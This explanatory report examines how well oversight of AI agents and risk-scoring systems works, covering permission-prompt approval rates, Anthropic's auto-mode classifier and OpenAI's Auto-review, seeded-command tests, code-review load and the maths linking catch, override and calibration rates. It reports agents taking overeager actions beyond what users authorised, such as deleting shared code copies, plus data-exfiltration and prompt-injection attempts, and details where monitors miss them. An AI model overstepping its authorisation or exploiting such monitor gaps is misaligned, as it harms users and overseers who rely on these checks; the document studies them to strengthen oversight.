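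Better models could explain part of the rise in automatic approval, because by their 750th session users often had a newer, more trustworthy model than in their tenth. But better models should also reduce interruptions, as seems to have happened among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

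If dissatisfied users leave, the trend could appear without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 200 of the second are still active at 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 43%. Interruptions could rise in the same way if people who actively steer the agent are more likely to stay. Following the same users over time would remove this effect, but not the effect of the default settings, which at the time made new users start with manual approval.

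### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that constant prompting made people pay less attention. The company built *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

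The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at greater length, but only about actions that the first flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so persuasive text there cannot influence the decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

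Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set contained *overeager* actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it also tried to delete shared copies of the code.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
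| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

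The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may also miss those more often. Anthropic says auto mode is better than having no prompts at all, but may be worse than carefully checking every action.

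### How often people catch a dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the classifier with ordinary users. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Users were still willing to refuse, though rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision.

If the 93% and 97% figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate more than halved between the two reports. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the people who refused most may have stopped receiving prompts. The rate also excludes much of the agent's activity, since 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

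Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

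These testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an independent experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who approved actions one by one refused 142 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (60%). The difference between 14% and 60% suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on the task, the number of prompts and how obvious the danger is.

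Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Across all sessions, however, auto mode could have the higher rate. If the systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, they would catch such actions in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

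### Comparable figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has built a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox. OpenAI reports that on internal traffic from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that needed review. Counting actions that stayed inside the sandbox as approved raises the rate to 99.93%. The two rates imply that about one action in 13 needed review. Because both rates describe the same decisions, a developer could raise its reported approval rate just by changing which actions it counts.

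These rates describe the reviewing agent, not how often people refuse approval. According to Claw Times, which summarises OpenAI's post, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. That figure is not directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, using attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference came from the models. Without these safeguards, the success rate averaged 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models and was 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had very few attacks left to stop, while Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds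 of those that would otherwise have worked.

### Code review when output doubles

Developers also review the code that agents produce, usually as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a colleague checks before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

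| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, which means the number without review rose about ninefold.

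He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

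Other organisations show signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for changes with and without detectable AI use. Longer changes could lower this measure even if reviewers were just as careful.

A stable approval rate is especially hard to interpret when the number of actions to review rises. The table uses assumed numbers for one person who reviews an agent's actions.

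| Situation | Requests | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 97% |
| Volume doubles, same attention | 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 44 | 97% |
| Volume doubles, less attention | 2,000 | 20 | 8 | 52 | 97% |

The person approves two dangerous actions in the first row, four in the second and 12 in the third. Even a steady reviewer approves more dangerous actions when there are more requests, unless the agent becomes safer. A reviewer with no extra time would also have half as long for each request.

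### Why counting refusals is not enough

Users differ too much for one refusal rate to describe them all. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of work explained 2%. Developers who review code carefully may not review an agent's actions as carefully. Among those who said they checked all or most of the agent's code carefully, 61% often let some type of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

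A user can also approve something harmful without being careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a short command that ran a long script. Users may notice the harm much later or never, since a leaked password, for example, leaves no mark on the finished code. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

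Some users approve an agent's actions first and correct them afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 52% checked the result once the agent finished. If a user approved a file change and undid it ten minutes later, a log of prompts would show only the approval. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat it as a lasting preference.

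### What to measure as well

An organisation can start by reporting how many actions ran without any human decision, with separate counts for deletions, access to secrets and other risky types. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and tracking which code they no longer review. Also reporting the number of requests per reviewer would show whether reviewers' load is growing while the approval rate stays stable.

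The log should also link each approval to any later interruption or reversal and record the reason. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. This would help separate objections to danger from disagreements about how to do the work.

Seeded prompts directly measure how often users catch dangerous actions, as projected images of weapons do in baggage screening. Anthropic's method changes only the text on the screen, so approving the prompt does not run anything dangerous. An organisation would need about 105 seeded prompts early in sessions and about 105 late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% at the 5% significance level. With one prompt per session, a large team could collect these quickly, but an individual user could not.

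To find harm that nobody reported, the organisation can review a random sample of completed actions, including those that ran automatically. Anthropic graded its flagged sessions on two scales, the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Applying both scales to a random sample would avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's comparison, though people would need to check some of the automatic grades. As with safety classifiers, risky cases should be sampled at a higher rate, and the results weighted to correct for this.

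## What the two signals together say about a control's reliability

The *catch rate* is the share of all harmful cases that a control stops. It depends on both the score and the reviewer, and neither a calibration check nor an override rate measures it. An override here is a reviewer's decision to release a flagged case.

### Deriving the catch rate

A control with a review threshold stops a harmful case only if the score flags it and the reviewer then stops it. Let r be the share of harmful cases that the score flags, and d the share of flagged harmful cases that the reviewer stops. Then

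catch rate = r × d

This holds even if reviewers rely on the score, because d counts only harmful cases that the score has already flagged.

The override rate also depends on d, but not on r. With p for the harmful share of flagged cases and f for the share of harmless flagged cases that the reviewer stops, it is

override rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The table applies both formulas to four invented situations, all with r = 0.8.

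| Situation | p | d | f | Override rate | Catch rate | Harmful cases let through per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 66% | 72% | 105 |
| Flagged cases less often harmful | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 74% | 72% | 70 |
| Reviewer misses more | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 74% | 54% | 171 |
| Both change | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 66% | 56% | 110 |

At the starting point, 1,000 flagged cases include 300 harmful ones. The score misses another 75 because it flags only 80% of harmful cases. The reviewer stops 270 of the 300, so 105 harmful cases get through.

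The override rate rises by the same amount in the second and third rows. In the second, the reviewer is as good as before but receives more harmless cases. In the third, the reviewer releases almost a third of the harmful cases.

In the last row, the override rate is back at 66%, although the catch rate has fallen to 56%. The reviewer releases more of the harmful cases and fewer of the harmless ones, and these changes cancel out in the override rate. The number of harmful cases that get through also hardly changes, because there are fewer harmful cases to begin with. An institution that tracked both its override rate and its incidents could therefore miss the fall in the catch rate.

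The catch rate can also fall while p, d and f stay the same. Suppose the score misses a new kind of harm, so the number of harmful cases rises from 375 to 500 but the score still flags only 300 of them. Then r is 0.6 and the catch rate is 54%, while the override rate remains 66%.

### What the two signals can establish

If the scores are calibrated, an institution can estimate p and r from them. It can use the average score of the flagged cases as its estimate of p. At the starting point, the scores of the flagged cases add up to 300 and those of the unflagged cases to 75, so r is 300/375, or 0.8.

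The override rate then sets a limit on d. Even if every case that the reviewer stopped was harmful,

d ≤ (1 − override rate) / p

With an override rate of 74% and p = 0.30, d is at most 87% and the catch rate at most 69%. The institution would know that its catch rate had fallen from 72%, but not how far. A reviewer who stopped a random 26% of flagged cases would have the same override rate but a catch rate of only 21%. If p had fallen to 0.20, the limit on d would be above 100%, so it would not restrict d at all. A calibration check shows which value of p to use, which helps the institution decide whether an override rate of 74% is a warning.

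*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not really reviewing. But the two rates can match even when the reviewer picks flags at random. At the starting point, 70% of flags are false and the reviewer overrides 66%, which looks reasonable. A reviewer who released a random 70% of flags would match the error rate exactly, yet the catch rate would be 24%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

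### Reading the patterns

In the table below, scores are "too high" when less harm occurs than they predict.

| Calibration | Override rate | Possible causes | Tests to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Nothing has changed; reviewers' errors cancel out; a new harm escapes the score | Seeded test items; random audit of unflagged cases |
| Stable | Rising | Reviewers are more lenient or overloaded; the mix of cases or reviewers has changed | Seeded test items; override rates by case type, reviewer and workload |
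| Stable | Falling | Reviewers rely more on the score; they are stricter; the tool's recommendations have changed | Review without sight of the score; running the old version on new cases |
| Too high | Rising | Harm is rarer and reviewers recognise this; reviewers are also more lenient | Seeded test items; second review of released cases |
| Too high | Stable or falling | Treatment prevents the predicted harm; stricter reviewers hide harmful outcomes; reviewers trust inflated scores | Withholding some alerts at random; outcomes for some stopped cases; review without sight of the score |
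| Too low | Falling | Harm is more common and reviewers stop more of it; reviewers are also stricter | Audit of unflagged cases; seeded test items |
| Too low | Stable or rising | Harm is more common and reviewers miss it; lenient reviewers release more harm, which raises observed harm | Seeded test items; second review of released cases |

Stable calibration and a stable override rate are weak evidence that a control still works. If the average score of flagged cases fell to 20% along with p, both would be stable in the last of the four situations above, and the institution would have no reason to investigate unless it also measured d.

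### When reviewers follow the score

Calibration and overrides provide separate evidence only if reviewers judge cases for themselves. Suppose reviewers stop every flagged case that scores at least 50% and release the rest. If 340 of 1,000 flagged cases score that high, reviewers release the other 660, so the override rate is 66%. If the scores then drift upwards until 450 cases reach 50%, with no change in actual harm, the override rate falls to 55%. Reviewers appear to agree more with the score even though it has become less accurate.

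Reviewers who follow the score can also hide miscalibration if the institution uses their decisions as labels. Suppose 1,000 flagged cases have an average score of 40%, but only 300 are harmful. Reviewers who judged every case correctly would label 300 harmful, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.75. If they judged half the cases correctly and followed the score on the other half, labelling 40% of those harmful, the ratio would rise to 0.88. If they followed the score on every case, the ratio would be 1.

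A stated risk can also affect how hard a reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When told the correct error rate, the models looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. People may respond less strongly, but the result suggests that a score that understates risk can lower both r and d. Fewer harmful cases then reach the threshold, and reviewers take less care checking those that do.

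### Audits of unflagged cases

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising programming agents, distinguishes how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Override rates and review times measure only what reviewers visibly did.

Estimating r requires a random audit of unflagged cases. If a share q of all unflagged cases were harmful, auditors who examined n of them would find no harm with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%, roughly 3/n. If auditors find no harm in 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%.

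A bound of 0.1% is more reassuring when the control leaves fewer cases unflagged. If there are 9,000 unflagged cases and 300 harmful flagged ones, the score missed at most about nine harmful cases, and r is at least 97%. If there are 999,000 unflagged cases, the score could have missed about 1,000 harmful ones, and r could be as low as 23%. Auditors can also miss harm, and if they recognise only 90% of harmful cases, the bound rises to about 0.11%.

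The same calculation also applies to tests of the monitoring system. Oda (2026) reports in *What Changed?* that a drift monitor raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs. Using a slightly more cautious version of the bound, Oda notes that the monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be about 9%.

### Blind review and double review

An institution can measure how much the score influences reviewers by hiding it in a random sample of cases. If reviewers stop 45% of flagged cases when they see the score and 34% when they do not, the score accounts for the difference. About 310 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. The sample should include unflagged cases, because otherwise reviewers would know that every case in their queue had a high score.

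The comparison shows whether the score changes decisions, but not whether it improves them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes testing for improvement by randomly providing or withholding the AI recommendation and comparing the accuracy of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. The trial is single-blinded so that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the person's decision. This design is possible even where the law requires a person to decide.

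With *double review*, an institution can estimate d from ordinary cases. A second reviewer judges the same flagged cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decisions, and an expert confirms which of the stopped cases were harmful. Suppose 300 cases are harmful and each reviewer finds 270 of them. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, 243 cases are found by both. The first reviewer caught 243 of the 270 that the second found, or 90%, which matches the true value of d, 270 out of 300.

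The estimate is too high if both reviewers miss the same cases. If 30 of 300 harmful cases look harmless to everyone, both reviewers find the same 270, and d appears to be 100%. Seeded test items can reveal such a shared weakness, but only if someone already knows what kind of harm to plant.

### Checking an alarm

An alarm can occur even when a control has not become worse. Farran notes that a calibration monitor can raise an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to check the direction of the change. Small samples can also cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, the population stability index raised false alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 cases. A stricter significance level substantially reduced false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive.

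*KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off for clinical risk models in 48 runs with artificial drift. Doubling the alarm threshold increased the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring windows to 52, but the monitor detected drift in 38 runs instead of 41. In the runs where it did detect drift, the degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of 1,800.

Suppose a hospital expects real drift about once in 100 windows. Over those windows, the lower threshold would produce about ten false alarms and the higher one about two. The higher threshold would therefore avoid eight unnecessary investigations, but a degraded model would score another 1,600 patients. It would be the better choice only if one unnecessary investigation were worse than having the degraded model score 200 patients. The higher threshold would also miss more cases of drift, which further weakens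 the case for it.

The next step is to find out what has changed. Oda's monitor uses the identity

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Here Z records whether a case is old or new, X is its inputs, Y is its outcome, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The monitor trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones using their inputs, and another using both inputs and outcomes. If adding the outcomes does not help the classifier tell them apart, the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If the old and new inputs hardly overlap, the monitor reports that it cannot compare them.

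This diagnosis can prevent unnecessary retraining. In one of Oda's simulations, only the inputs changed, and retraining on 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. In another, the relation changed, and retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. However, the monitor needs outcomes to detect a changed relation, so when Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, detection came 1,000 cases later.

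### Choosing a response

Suppose a control receives 10,000 cases, 375 of them harmful. The score flags 1,000 cases. As in the third situation above, the reviewer stops 68% of the harmful flagged cases and 8% of the harmless ones. The table compares possible responses and assumes that a lower threshold doubles the number of flagged cases and raises r from 0.80 to 0.92.

| Response | Reviews | Harmful cases let through | Harmless cases stopped |
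|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 171 | 56 |
| Lower threshold, same attention | 2,000 | 140 | 132 |
| Lower threshold, d falls to 0.55 | 2,000 | 185 | 132 |
| Second reviewer checks released cases | 1,740 | 106 | 108 |
| Suspend the score and review 1,000 random cases | 1,000 | 350 | 77 |

Lowering the threshold catches more harm only if reviewers can handle the additional cases. In this example, it makes the control worse if d falls below 59%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of decline under heavy volume "oversight saturation" and warns that it can develop unnoticed long before a particular failure gets through. An institution should therefore measure d again after changing the threshold.

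**Recalibration** is appropriate when the scores are wrong for a reason other than treatment preventing the predicted harm. If the ranking is still sound, recalibrating scores that are too low can flag the same additional cases as lowering the threshold, and so create the same extra work, but it also shows reviewers the correct risk. It would not help in this example, where the reviewer is at fault.

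Adding reviewers helps if the existing ones have too little time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision, and tracking the length of the queue. If reviewers have enough time but miss harm because they lack practice, hiring more people who also lack practice will achieve little. In the table, adding a second reviewer prevents 65 harms but requires 740 more reviews and stops 52 more harmless cases. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same cases.

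A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same reliability target required human review of 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Suspending the score while cases continue to arrive can be worse than using a faulty one. In the example, reviewers who chose 1,000 cases at random would see only about 38 of the 375 harmful ones. Suspension protects people only if the institution also stops the activity or has another way to find risky cases. The institution should test either measure before it is needed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising how to halt a system and recording how long this takes.

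To choose among these responses, an institution has to put a cost on each kind of error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models as overseers, treats the balance between misses and false alarms as a decision about expected cost:

expected cost = C_miss × miss rate + C_FA × false-alarm rate

C_miss and C_FA are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. To calculate the total cost of a control, an institution can multiply these costs by the corresponding numbers in the table and add the cost of the reviews. The cost of a false alarm should include the time it takes from other cases. *Beyond Accuracy* warns that an overly suspicious automatic overseer sends correct work back to the people whose workload it was meant to reduce.

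### Choosing interventions on a budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a system that chooses a response automatically. It works as follows:

1. Monitors compare recent cases with older ones. From the results, the controller estimates the probability that nothing has changed, that the inputs have changed, that their relation to the outcome has changed, or that one subgroup has changed.
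2. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate.
3. If the bound is at or below a target, the controller chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model to recent inputs and requesting more labels. It weighs the expected benefit of each action against its cost.
4. If the bound is above the target, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It also schedules a return to an earlier model, or retraining, with a minimum waiting time between such interventions.

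Recalibration costs 0.2 units, handing over cases 0.3, returning to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12. The expected benefits come from simulated drift. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, retraining reduced the error rate by about 10.5 percentage points and recalibration by 2. When only the inputs had changed, the reductions were 8.5 and 3.5 points, so recalibration, which is much cheaper, compared more favorably with retraining.

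Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on streams of labelled data. On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, a system that only raised alarms exceeded the 20% error target in 46 time steps. The controller exceeded it in seven steps without the upper bound and in none with the bound. The controller cost 24.6 units, compared with 41.5 for retraining on a schedule, and intervened less often when the error rate was already acceptable.

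These figures do not fit the paper's own definitions. A violation is any step in which the error rate is above the target, and recovery time is the number of steps until it is back at or below the target. A controller with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, but the reported time is 62 steps. The upper bound is also a problem. For n labels, it adds

√[ln(π²n² / 6δ) / (2n)]

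to the observed error rate, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The settings allow at most 64 labels per step. Even if none of the 64 revealed an error, the bound would be about 31%, and the controller would hand over its cases every time. The experiments must have used more labels or a tighter bound than the paper describes.

The controller is also built on the assumption that human review works. Its error rate excludes the cases it hands over, so its safety results would be the same even if a reviewer missed a third of the harm. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that handing over cases can increase people's workload, but they did not measure how well people then performed. An institution using such a controller would need to include d in its estimate of risk. It would also have to reserve some labels for random audits, because the bound is valid only for random samples.

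### Who responds

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for assigning these tasks to people. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a standard much closer to the catch rate than to the override rate. In their framework, overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. This happens in at least three layers:

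- **Real-time oversight** deals with single cases, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and can change the model, the task or the organisation.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring a hospital to retrain a model.

Drift in calibration or overrides is mainly a matter for systemic oversight, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly notice that the team's override rate has risen from 66% to 74%. But reviewers may be the first to notice an unusual kind of error, so they need a way to report it. In the framework's radiology example, the radiologist overrides a wrong result, and clinical safety officers review emerging patterns. The clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

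To act, overseers also need to receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the circumstances. An alarm about reviewers' catch rate is of little use if it goes to an engineer who can retrain the model but cannot change staffing.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They did not test whether using the template reduces harm, and they list evaluating oversight as an open problem. But filling in the template revealed a weakness in the hiring example, where two people had formal responsibility for oversight and each might have left a problem to the other. An institution can avoid this by naming, for each alarm, one person who must respond and has the authority to suspend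 the system.
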